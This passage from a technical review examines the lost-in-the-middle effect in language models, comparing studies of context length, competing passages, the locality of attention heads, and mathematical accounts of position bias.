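Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the context and the question at the end, with filler in between, and separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. When essays extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from the multiple-choice exam MMLU without an error. Its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24 percent.

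They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral-7B: no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths problems | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
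| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Hidden tokens cannot compete for attention, so Du and colleagues attribute the losses to length itself. Liu replies that masking also creates a long gap in the position numbers, of a kind that does not occur in training. On MMLU, Liu reproduced the effect with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. But in the test with the river's code, hiding the filler cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to about 50 percent at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible barely reduced it. Du and colleagues' own result for Llama on the coding task also supports Liu's explanation, since the model lost 50 points with hidden filler and only 19 with visible whitespace.

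Another of their experiments had no such gap, with visible whitespace at the start of the context and the evidence right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Local heads are a poor explanation for this loss because the evidence was already in the nearby text they attend to.

Whitespace may not be neutral either. When Liu added about 4,000 tokens to MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5 percent with neutral text and 36.0 percent with whitespace, compared with 59.1 percent without filler. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, where length may still harm reasoning. The effect probably also depends on the model. With up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11 points on any of Du and colleagues' four tasks.

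The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu's main task only requires the model to find a fact and copy it, and Du and colleagues agree that models can usually do that in a long context. The losses Du and colleagues report arise when the model has to use what it has found. When they had Mistral recite a school maths problem and then solve it from the recitation alone, its accuracy at about 26,000 tokens rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent.

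### Rival passages at a fixed length

In most real documents, the competing text consists of passages on the right topic that do not contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled 128,000-token contexts with such passages and harmless filler in varying proportions. Raising the share of competing passages from zero to a tenth caused a disproportionate part of the decline in performance. On one set of questions, it accounted for 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline.

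Attention scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. The evidence scored 7 to 10 points above the harmless filler but only 2 to 3 points above the related passages. On average, related passages scored 5.83 points above filler, and since *e*^5.83 is about 340, a token in a related passage adds about 340 times as much to the softmax sum as a filler token. If related passages replace a tenth of the filler, the combined contribution of filler and related passages to the sum grows about 35-fold. Replacing the remaining filler increases it only about tenfold more.

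Other studies find smaller effects at a fixed length:

- Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, removed distracting documents and lengthened the remaining ones to compensate, which kept the evidence in about the same place. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 improved by 5 to 10 percent, while Qwen2 hardly changed. When the distractors were random, the larger models did better with more documents.
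- Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave the small model Phi-2 the right excerpt and 19 closely related ones. It answered 24.5 percent of questions exactly, compared with 52.5 percent when it had only the right excerpt. Swapping 15 of the 19 for less related excerpts of the same length raised the score to 30.5 percent. Four strong rivals remained, which may be why the recovery was so limited.
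- Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, tested lookup in 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 was perfect when the other records were unrelated and 89 percent accurate when all of them had the same form but named different people. That is only four errors in 36 responses, but here the right record was identifiable, unlike in Liu's contradictory contexts.

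Ghaffari and colleagues also explain that length and competition are hard to separate in natural text because each added passage may match the question well by accident. If the scores of irrelevant passages are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of *N* scores is roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, or 3.0 for 100 passages and 4.3 for 10,000. Real attention scores did not follow this distribution exactly, but the highest were usually about as large as predicted.

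Some results do not fit a pure competition account. Gao and colleagues started with a context that was one-fifth related passages and four-fifths random ones, and removed only random passages. As the context shrank to about 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about as much as it did when they started with the reverse mixture and removed related passages. If related passages dominate the softmax sum, removing random ones should have improved accuracy only a little. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more than the repetitive filler on which Gao and colleagues measured attention, or length itself may reduce accuracy.

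By contrast, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) found little benefit from deleting filler in a test where the model was already doing well. Claude Opus answered 95 to 100 percent of one set of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of filler, and 95 percent when three-quarters of the context was removed but the evidence was kept. Cutting the context to the same size without protecting the evidence reduced its accuracy to 30 percent.

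The type of filler may also affect recent models less. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41 to 50 percent across five types of distractor, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores did not differ reliably between any two types. The types included essays, computer code and Wikipedia text, which may not have contained any competing answers.

### Length without a position effect

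Hong and colleagues tested irrelevant text and distractors. In one test, the needle is a writing tip from a college classmate, and a distractor gives a tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length.

Performance also fell with length when the added text was merely irrelevant, and fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. This qualifies Liu's result, because Liu's question repeats the evidence almost word for word, and irrelevant text matters less when the match is that close.

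Yet Hong and colleagues saw no notable difference between 11 needle positions in this test, so the models lost accuracy as the input grew without showing the lost-in-the-middle effect. The models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, which neither length nor position explains. Hong and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they leave the mechanism open.

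### What competition means for local heads

In Liu's neutral contexts, the small models still found the code, even though thousands of tokens often separated the evidence from the question. Text therefore does not harm retrieval just by being near the question. Random numbers or a repeated sentence apparently score too low in the heads that attend to the evidence to take much weight from it, even if local heads were attending to that filler.

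Strong competing text can cause errors even when it is farther from the question than the correct answer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories and asked for the latest value in each. The latest value is always nearer to the question than the older values in its category, so a preference for nearby text should help. But accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and the errors were mostly older values. A control with constant input length showed a similar decline.

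Uneven attention can also be harmless when no other text competes with the answer. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, Ghaffari and colleagues found that average attention to 20 or 50 filler sentences was U-shaped, but the model retrieved a secret code every time. With 50 filler sentences, adding one decoy that had the same wording but a different number cut accuracy to 67 percent, and adding two cut it to 33 percent. As in Liu's test, though, nothing indicated which number was correct.

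A preference for nearby text could still matter when the evidence and competing text have similar attention scores. Suppose a head gives the evidence a score of 5 and the competing text 4.5, and other tokens receive negligible weight. The evidence then receives 62 percent of the attention weight. If being nearer to the question adds 1 point to the competing text's score, the evidence's share drops to 38 percent.

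Ghaffari and colleagues' rerun of the original document test is compatible with such an interaction. Gemma-3-4B answered 52.5 percent of questions correctly when the right document came first out of 20, and 32.5 to 40 percent when it was elsewhere. With the right document kept first, going from 10 to 30 documents made almost no difference. But the rerun had only 40 questions, and accuracy did not rise above that lower range when the right document came last, so it shows primacy more clearly than recency. A more direct test would keep the length, the evidence and the competing text the same, and compare placing the competing text before the evidence with placing it between the evidence and the question. If a preference for nearby text reduces the model's use of the evidence, accuracy should be lower when the competing text is in between.

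## Where attention heads look when they are observed

Accuracy tests record only a model's answers. To find out whether its heads favour nearby text, researchers run the model on ordinary documents, record the attention weights, and reduce each head's weights to a score. Researchers use several such scores, which can give conflicting results for the same head.

### Measures of locality

The simplest score is the share of a head's weight that falls within a fixed window, such as the latest 128 tokens. A head counts as local if its share exceeds a threshold. Another score is the average distance the head reads. If $a_{t,s}$ is the weight that position *t* gives to token *s*, and *R* is the set of positions examined, the average distance is

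$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

A head's average attention distance can be misleading because the head may put no weight on tokens at that distance. For example, a head with 90 percent of its weight on the previous token and 10 percent on the token 1,000 positions back has an average distance of about 101 tokens.

Some researchers rank the heads instead of setting a threshold. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) sorts heads by average distance and labels a fixed share, such as the lowest 30 percent, as local. This rule gives every model the same proportion of local heads, so it cannot show whether a model has many of them.

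The result also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a head at the end of a 10,000-token context gives 50 percent of its attention weight to the first token (a sink), 15 percent to the current token, 20 percent to tokens about 20 positions back, and 15 percent to a passage about 800 positions back.

| Tokens counted | Share within 128 tokens | Share within 1,024 tokens | Average distance |
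|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 50% | 5,124 tokens |
| All but the sink | 70% | 100% | 248 tokens |
| All but the sink and the current token | 57% | 100% | 354 tokens |

With a 128-token window and a threshold of 60 percent, this head counts as local only if the sink is excluded and the current token is included. With a 1,024-token window, it is entirely local once the sink is excluded. Its average distance, including the sink and the current token, is greater than the 5,000-token average of a head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole context. Real heads show the same distortion. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), a head with 94 percent of its weight on the first token had an average distance of 94 percent of the context, which makes an almost idle head appear to be a long-range one.

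There is a case for leaving out the current token too, because a head that reads its own position moves no information between tokens.

These choices affect how well a model performs when its most local heads are restricted to recent tokens. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3 models from most to least local in six ways, then restricted the most local half to the latest 1,024 tokens. The full 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1 on needle tests. With half its heads restricted, it scored 84.4 when the ranking used the share of attention weight within the window, 67.6 when it used the distance of the most-attended token, and 89.3 when it was borrowed from head-pruning methods. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, restricting the heads chosen by share cut the score from 92.7 to 12.3, because the model needed what many of these seemingly local heads read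 outside the window.

### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin's census of all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B is the most detailed so far. It used 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. At 102,400 positions, Oskin excluded the weight on attention sinks and sorted the rest by where it fell.

| Where the weight falls | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2% |
| Previous token | 8.1% |
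| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens, such as articles and commas, 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Text structure, such as sentence starts and numbers | 5.8% |

The first five rows add up to 52.5 percent. At the end of a window, the tokens they cover make up about 3 percent of the text, so the preference for nearby text is strong, and it may be stronger than the total suggests. Oskin argues that heads put weight on distant function tokens, much as they do on sinks, because it has almost no effect on the next-token prediction there. Excluding the row for distant function tokens raises the nearby share to 63 percent.

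When Oskin grouped the heads by the category that received the most weight, distant content came first in 490 heads, the previous token in 214, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back in 208, and the current token in 69. The remaining 43 heads put the most weight on other categories. This grouping overstates distant reading because it splits nearby text into five categories but puts all distant content in one. A head with 12 percent of its weight in each of four nearby categories and 15 percent on distant content would be counted under distant content. After merging the categories into four families, Oskin found 191 heads that were almost purely local and 674 that mixed local reading with distant content and function tokens. The other 159 mixed two families, and no head read distant text almost exclusively.

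The distribution of non-sink attention hardly changed with depth. Nearby text received 48 to 57 percent of it in every group of layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports a different pattern in other models, where the share of attention on the latest five tokens was highest in early layers. That share is a fraction of all attention, including attention to sinks, so it falls when sinks receive more, even if the layer distributes the rest of its attention in the same way.

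The census has an important limit as evidence about the lost-in-the-middle effect because its windows are shorter than the 3,000-token contexts in which Nelson Liu and colleagues first measured the effect, and far shorter than the 32,768 tokens Mistral-7B accepts. A word that counts as far away in the census may be only three sentences back. Oskin identified 16 heads that were especially good at copying from earlier occurrences of a word. In about a tenth of cases, they copied correctly where a simple text-matching rule chose the wrong occurrence, but the median distance in those cases was only 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other. The census doesn't measure how the same heads divide their weight when the evidence is 15,000 tokens away. It also averages over every position in a novel, whereas a model answering a question about a long document needs the evidence at only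 a few positions.

### Heads that switch with the query

Averages also hide changes within a single head, which can attend locally at one token and far back at the next. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) classed heads separately for every token the model generated. They counted a head as local for a token if at least 60 percent of its weight fell within a 128-token window made up of the first 16 tokens in the context, included to cover the sinks, and the latest 112. By this rule, the hypothetical head above is local, since 85 percent of its weight is on the sink and nearby tokens.

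In Llama-3-8B, some heads were local more than 95 percent of the time, others less than half of the time, and a third group varied in between. Locality also depended on the task. When Donhauser and colleagues kept a long context but replaced the question about it with a request to describe language models in a few sentences, almost every head outside the first layer became local. So a head may read nearby text because nothing farther back is relevant to the current token, rather than because it has a fixed bias toward nearby text. Recording attention on ordinary prose does not show which explanation is correct. The heads do have stable tendencies, though, since their order from most to least local was similar across tasks.

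Donhauser and colleagues can often predict whether a head will be local without computing its scores for distant tokens. They calculate the nearby tokens' contribution to the softmax sum exactly and estimate the rest by treating the distant scores as draws from a normal distribution. If *T* distant tokens have scores with mean μ and variance σ², their estimated contribution is

$$T\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

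For example, 8,000 distant tokens whose scores have mean 0 and variance 1 contribute about 13,200 to the total. The head is local if the nearby tokens contribute 30,000, which is 69 percent of the total, but not if they contribute 10,000, which is 43 percent.

The estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 to 5, but the nearby and distant contributions usually differ by a factor of 15 to 50, so the label is often still correct. It was always correct for the half of the heads that were most consistently local. Taking the mean and variance from a string of random words of similar length, instead of from the text itself, gave more reliable results across tasks. This suggests that whether a head is local at a given moment depends in large part on its query and the nearby keys.

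The method can misclassify a head as local when the head is about to attend to a distant needle, because one passage with very high scores barely changes the mean and variance of thousands of others. Benchmark results suggest that such mistakes were rare or did little harm in most of the tests.

Scores on those benchmarks also hint that local reading is not the main obstacle to using distant content. Confining a fixed set of up to 60 percent of heads to their windows did not reduce scores, and choosing the heads afresh for each token raised the limit to about 90 percent. For Qwen2-7B with 16,000-token inputs, confining 85 percent of heads, chosen for each token using the full attention scores, raised the average score by more than 15 points. This case is unusual because the model's original score was very low.

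### Recency inside heads that retrieve

Some heads other than local heads also prefer nearby text. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models and tested their heads with a method from memory research. They showed each model 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated the sequence, and recorded each head's scores from every token in the second copy to every token in the first. An induction head gives its highest score to the token just after the matching one in the first copy. Scores that also rise steadily towards the end of the first copy indicate recency, while scores that rise towards its beginning indicate primacy.

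After training on Wikipedia articles, most heads showed a pattern of this kind. Heads in layers near the input combined recency with primacy, while those near the output combined recency with contiguity, a preference for tokens close to the match. This preference usually faded within two to four tokens.

Mistry and colleagues measured recency bias in the heads that gave their highest score to the token after the match. By the end of training, 20 of the 144 heads in the smaller model did this. They left out the 50 tokens on either side of the match and fitted a straight line to the other scores. The slope was zero before training, 0.0015 per token after 1,000 training steps and about 0.003 after 3,000. At 0.003, the nearer of two equally good matches 300 tokens apart scores 0.9 points higher, which would give it about 2.5 times the attention weight. This kind of bonus could produce competition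 inside a retrieving head.

The slope also depended on how strongly the model encoded position. Doubling the strength of the position signal during training raised the slope to 0.0053, and removing the signal brought it to zero, although a few other heads still attended slightly more to recent tokens. Perplexity stayed between 19.7 and 19.8, so these models could predict text equally well with or without recency in their induction-like heads. But their inputs were at most 1,024 tokens long, and Mistry and colleagues did not test whether a steeper slope made early items harder to recall. In models trained on larger samples of web text, the scores often followed curves too irregular for a single slope to describe.

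### Position bias layer by layer

Heads pass information through many layers, so another approach is to measure how much each position contributes to the final prediction at each layer. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured this in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. Their method gradually turns a blank input into the real one and adds up how much the vector at each position changes the next token's logit. They slid a ten-word window through each text so that every word appeared in every position, which separates the effect of position from that of the words.

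The last two words accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the total in early layers, compared with the 20 percent expected if all positions mattered equally. Their share rose steadily until the final layer, where the last word accounted for almost all of the total. Primacy was weaker and peaked in early layers, where the first two words accounted for more than 25 percent in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, then declined. The profiles were nearly identical across eight texts and a version of one with its words shuffled, so they depend more on the model than on the content.

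Part of the rise in recency is unavoidable and doesn't show that deeper layers ignore distant text. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so anything it has learned from earlier words must be in that stream by the final layer. The method attributes that information to the last position, wherever it came from. Even a model that retrieved a fact perfectly from the start of its context would show complete recency in its final layer.

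In windows of 50 words, the middle positions contributed noticeably less than the ends, which Rahimi and colleagues call consistent with the lost-in-the-middle effect. The resemblance is suggestive, but the models were predicting the next word of a short passage rather than retrieving an answer. The measurements also cover whole layers, so they do not show which heads, local or otherwise, produced the dip.

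### Attention weight and influence

Even an exact record of attention weights can misstate what a head passes on. As with sinks, any token with a small value vector contributes little, however much weight it has. Direction matters too, since values that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it applies to. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also account for direction. If *o* is the attention output, *v* the token's value after the head's output matrix, and *a* its weight, the token's contribution is

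$$c = a \cdot \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot\cos(o,v)$$

Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention weight to nearby tokens whose value vectors have norm 0.2, 20 percent to a distant passage whose value vectors have norm 1, and the rest to a sink that adds nothing to the output. If all the value vectors point the same way, the nearby tokens contribute 0.12 and the distant passage 0.20. The head is mainly local when measured by its attention weights, but most of its output comes from the distant passage.

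Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which measure best identifies the tokens that matter by deleting the values of the highest-ranked tokens in four models and recording how much prediction worsened. Raw attention weight performed worst and their full measure performed best. They did not delete sinks, so sinks alone do not explain the difference. In model families that process both images and text and use full attention, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks in the image took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within it but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the output.

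The mismatch persists across the whole model. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) estimated how strongly small changes to each input token would affect the outputs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Total attention to a token correlated with this influence at 0.53, or 0.64 after weighting by value size. The researchers first removed the average effect of position, so the correlations describe tokens at similar points in a text. The correlations don't show whether nearby tokens as a group have more or less influence than their attention weight implies, which we would need to know to correct the census.

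Even when attention weight reaches the output, the weight alone doesn't show whether it helps. Most heads in Gemma-3-4B attended mainly to the first token or along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself or its close neighbours. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the diagonal pattern, like a sink, may be a place to put unneeded weight, a hypothesis based on looking at attention maps.

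There is direct evidence that other local heads do useful work. Tokenizers often split words into pieces that the model has to put back together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama-2-7B by splitting words that normally form one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They then took one early layer's attention output at the second piece and inserted it while the model was reading "err" and "or". Later layers represented the result more like "poor" than "error". Over thousands of such pairs, the swap moved the representation 53 percent of the way to the other word, and three heads accounted for 39 percentage points of that. The same swap had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary two-word phrases, so this attention is particularly important for joining the parts of a word.

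When a model fails to join the tokens of a split word, it can fail to recognize the word. Llama-2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology" when "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced". When the split was "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

How far back local heads attend also seems to depend on where the current token falls in a phrase. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), the heads with the shortest average attention distance attended to nearby tokens within a phrase such as "by the way", then to more distant tokens when a new phrase began.

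Heads that read distant text may depend on heads that attend to nearby tokens. Oskin used Mistral-7B's weight matrices to trace which earlier heads feed 248 heads that read distant text. For 167 of them, the strongest source was a head in the first two layers. Those source heads gave 49 percent of their attention to the previous token, compared with about 2 percent for heads in general. Oskin infers that they record the order of words in a passage while it is still nearby, so that the model can use that order later. In a small test with 40 questions, Oskin gave all distant tokens the same position, and Mistral-7B still identified which of two distant mentions came first 75 percent of the time. Oskin did not disable the source heads, so their role remains an inference.

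## Mathematical accounts of why the middle receives less weight

Several theories derive a position bias from features that all heads share, mainly the causal mask, the residual stream and the stacking of layers. They do not assume that any head specialises in nearby or distant text. Most of them model the influence of each token in the context, meaning how strongly the final position's vector depends on that token.

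### How stacked layers favour the start

Suppose a context has four tokens and, in every head, each token divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, the first token attends only to itself, the second gives half its weight to each of the first two, and the fourth, which is the final position, gives a quarter to each of the four.

In the second layer the final position averages the same four positions again, but they now hold mixtures. The first position still holds only the first token, which also makes up half of the second position, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The first token's share of the final position is therefore

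$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\approx 0.52$$

The same calculation gives 0.27 for the second token, 0.15 for the third and 0.06 for the fourth. The first token can reach the final position by four routes, one through each position, while the fourth token has only one.

Wu and colleagues prove that this happens with far less regular attention, as long as the model has no residual stream and its weight matrices stay within fixed limits. Under those conditions, softmax gives every visible token at least some minimum weight ε. Traced backwards from the final position, influence can move to earlier tokens but never to later ones, because of the causal mask. Each layer therefore moves a little more of it towards the start. With layers numbered from 0, the influence of token *j* after layer *t* is at most

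$$C\,(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon)^t$$

where *C* is a constant below 1. This limit shrinks exponentially for every token except the first, which ends up with all the influence in an infinitely deep model.

Even if every head is local, so that each token can attend only to the latest *w* tokens, influence still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. A real model made up entirely of such heads may have too few layers for anything from the start of a long document to reach the final position.

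Wu and colleagues also analyse heads whose scores fall by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. Up to constant factors, a token *x* positions back then has the influence

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes through the layers, which grows with distance, and the second is the penalty for distance. Their product peaks about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) tokens back. If *t* is 32 and *m*, the penalty per token, is 0.01, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back. Influence would then increase all the way back to the start of a 2,000-token context, but in a 10,000-token context it would be highest about two-thirds of the way through. The curve has a single peak in both cases, so it cannot be U-shaped. In the same analysis, RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

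### How the residual stream restores the end

In a real transformer, each layer adds its attention output to the residual stream instead of replacing what was there. A simple model of this takes a weighted average of each layer's attention matrix and the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. The table shows each token's influence on the final position in the four-token example for different numbers of layers and different weights on attention.

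| Layers | Share from attention | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 | All | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | Half | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 | One-eighth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

With two layers and an attention share of one-half, influence plotted by position forms a U. The fourth token keeps much of its influence because part of its vector reaches the end without passing through attention. With eight layers and the same share, the U disappears because little of that vector remains after eight halvings. Reducing the share to one-eighth restores the U.

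In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a more general version of Wu and colleagues' theorem. If the attention shares of all the layers add up to a finite total, later tokens keep some influence however deep the model is. If the total grows without limit, influence collapses onto the first token, as in the original theorem. Real models have a finite number of layers, so for them the theorem only describes a tendency.

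The residual stream does not guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence either. In a three-token counterexample from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the last token gives 98 percent of its attention to the middle token, which attends almost only to itself. The three tokens' influences are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token has by far the most. A head that attends to the previous token behaves in much the same way as the last token in this example.

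### A right arm one token wide

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves the case of uniform attention exactly for long contexts. Attention is close to uniform in an untrained model, because random queries and keys produce scores near zero. If *x* is a token's position as a fraction of the context, its influence after *H* layers of attention alone, relative to the average token, is

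$$\frac{(\ln(1/x))^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

The factorial in the denominator makes the influence of tokens in the middle tiny. With 24 layers, a token at the midpoint has roughly 10⁻²⁶ times the average influence. Chowdhury therefore calls the middle a dead zone, but the residual stream lets much of the influence pass through attention only once or twice, which greatly weakens the effect. If attention supplies 1/24 of each layer's result, Chowdhury's full formula gives a token at the midpoint about half the average influence.

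In the same solution, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the final token. The four-token example shows this pattern, with the third token having less influence than the second. In a real prompt, the final token usually belongs to the question or to the formatting after it, so a jump there cannot explain why models do better with evidence in the last of 20 documents than in the tenth.

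A broader advantage for the end of the context requires something that favours nearby tokens in general, such as local attention heads. Suppose half of the heads in one layer spread their attention evenly over 2,000 tokens and the other half spread theirs evenly over the latest 100. Each of the latest 100 tokens then receives an average weight of 0.00525 across the heads, and every other token receives 0.00025, a ratio of 21 to 1.

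### Other sources of recency

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, show that recency bias can arise without position encoding or training. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard length before attention. After one layer of causal attention, later tokens are averages over more vectors than earlier ones. If the vectors are random, they partly cancel, so the averages for later tokens are shorter. LayerNorm stretches them back to the standard length, which raises their attention scores in the second layer. Without LayerNorm, all the earlier tokens that a query can attend to have the same expected score.

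The size of this bias depends on the token vectors. Kim and colleagues simulated sequences of ten tokens and measured how often the later of two tokens had the higher score, where 50 percent means no bias. With 64-dimensional vectors that had no shared component, the result was 50.0 percent. When the vectors shared a component, as they do in trained models, it was 55.4 percent, and adding a residual connection reduced it to 54.6 percent. For vectors with no shared component, their formula gives almost no effect at realistic sizes, with scores in a 128-dimensional head ranging only from about 0.0001 to 0.0002 over 32,000 positions. Kim and colleagues did not include learned weights or RoPE, or test whether the bias affects performance.

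Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi come closer to modelling retrieval in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*. They treat tokens as points on a circle, each drawn towards the points before it, using methods from the physics of many interacting particles. Their retrieval score measures how close the final token ends up to the starting point of a chosen earlier token. For random contexts, they prove that the score is a U-shaped function of the chosen token's position, with a single lowest point, if nearer tokens attract more strongly and neither the attraction nor the depth is too large.

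In the model by Duerinckx and colleagues, recency comes from the preference for nearer tokens. Without that preference, their solution falls all the way from the start to the end. This is consistent with Chowdhury's result because the score covers only tokens before the final one, which get no boost in Chowdhury's solution either. However, Chowdhury argues that changing the position encoding only treats a symptom, while Duerinckx and colleagues infer that avoiding the U should require changing it.

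The effect in their model is also small, since it is inversely proportional to the number of tokens. To a first approximation, the retrieval score is the same at every position and no better than chance. With eight possible tokens and a context of 3,000, a one-point difference in their U-shaped correction changes the score by about 0.0001. Real models have lost 20 percentage points or more of accuracy in the middle, so if the bias begins this way, something must amplify it.

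*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) gives the most cautious account. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much the output would respond to a small change at each input position. In this analysis, the mask can amplify the response to early tokens, and the residual stream can preserve a preference for the end that already exists in how the model reads out its answer. Neither effect guarantees a U-shaped response, and the paper's conditions for one are sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with 48 positions, uniform attention and a readout set to draw 85 percent of its weight from the final token, the average response was 3.23 at the start, 0.14 in the middle and 1.35 at the end, relative to an overall average of 1.

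The table compares the assumptions and tests of the six accounts.

| Account | Attention it assumes | What favours the end | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Any pattern with bounded scores, no residual stream | A distance penalty, if there is one | Small attention-only networks |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues | An average over heads | The residual stream and any preference for nearby tokens | Ten trained models |
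| Chowdhury | Uniform | The residual stream, for the final token only | Qwen2-0.5B and two GPT-2 models, before and after training |
| Kim and colleagues | Determined by random token vectors | LayerNorm | Simulated scores for ten tokens |
| Duerinckx and colleagues | A pull towards similar tokens, stronger for nearer ones | The preference for nearer tokens | Simulated particles |
| Huan and Yuan | General in the theory, uniform in the simulation | A readout that favours the end | A simulation with 48 positions |

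### Untrained models

Chowdhury gave the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B random weights, fed it 2,048 tokens and measured how much a tiny change in each token's vector would alter the model's output. Plotted by token position, the effect formed a lopsided U that closely matched the formula, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, but the argument for this holds only while queries and keys are random, so we can infer little from it about RoPE in a trained model. Untrained GPT-2 models also had U-shaped curves.

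Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the trained version on 200 texts. The trained model's influence curve was still U-shaped, but the ratio between its highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Influence had also spread backwards from the final token over the last 10 to 15 percent of the context, and sharp spikes had appeared in the curve. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the joins, so the model had learned to respond to changes of topic.

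The broad advantage for the end therefore appeared during training, while the advantage for the start existed before training began. Chowdhury suggests that the dip in the middle persists because whatever limits the influence of middle tokens also weakens the gradients that would teach a model to use them. In a separate run, which used one text per step from a pool of 50, the dip deepened over the first 100 training steps. That is far too little training to produce a model that can retrieve anything.

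Other biases from random initialisation can outlast training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 random inputs through an untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters. The model predicted the same token up to 10 percent of the time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The random starting weights determined which token it favoured, and enough of the bias survived training to distinguish models that differed only in those weights. This bias favours certain output tokens rather than certain positions, but the researchers also link attention sinks to a difference between positions that exists before training.

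### Trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each of 256 tokens affected the probability of the predicted next token, averaged over 1,000 texts, and compared the result with three predictions. The first left out the residual stream, the second set attention's share at half, and the third estimated attention's share in each layer from the sizes of the vectors involved. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the context. The average error across three collections of text was 0.62 without the residual stream, 0.60 with the fixed share and 0.09 with the estimated shares.

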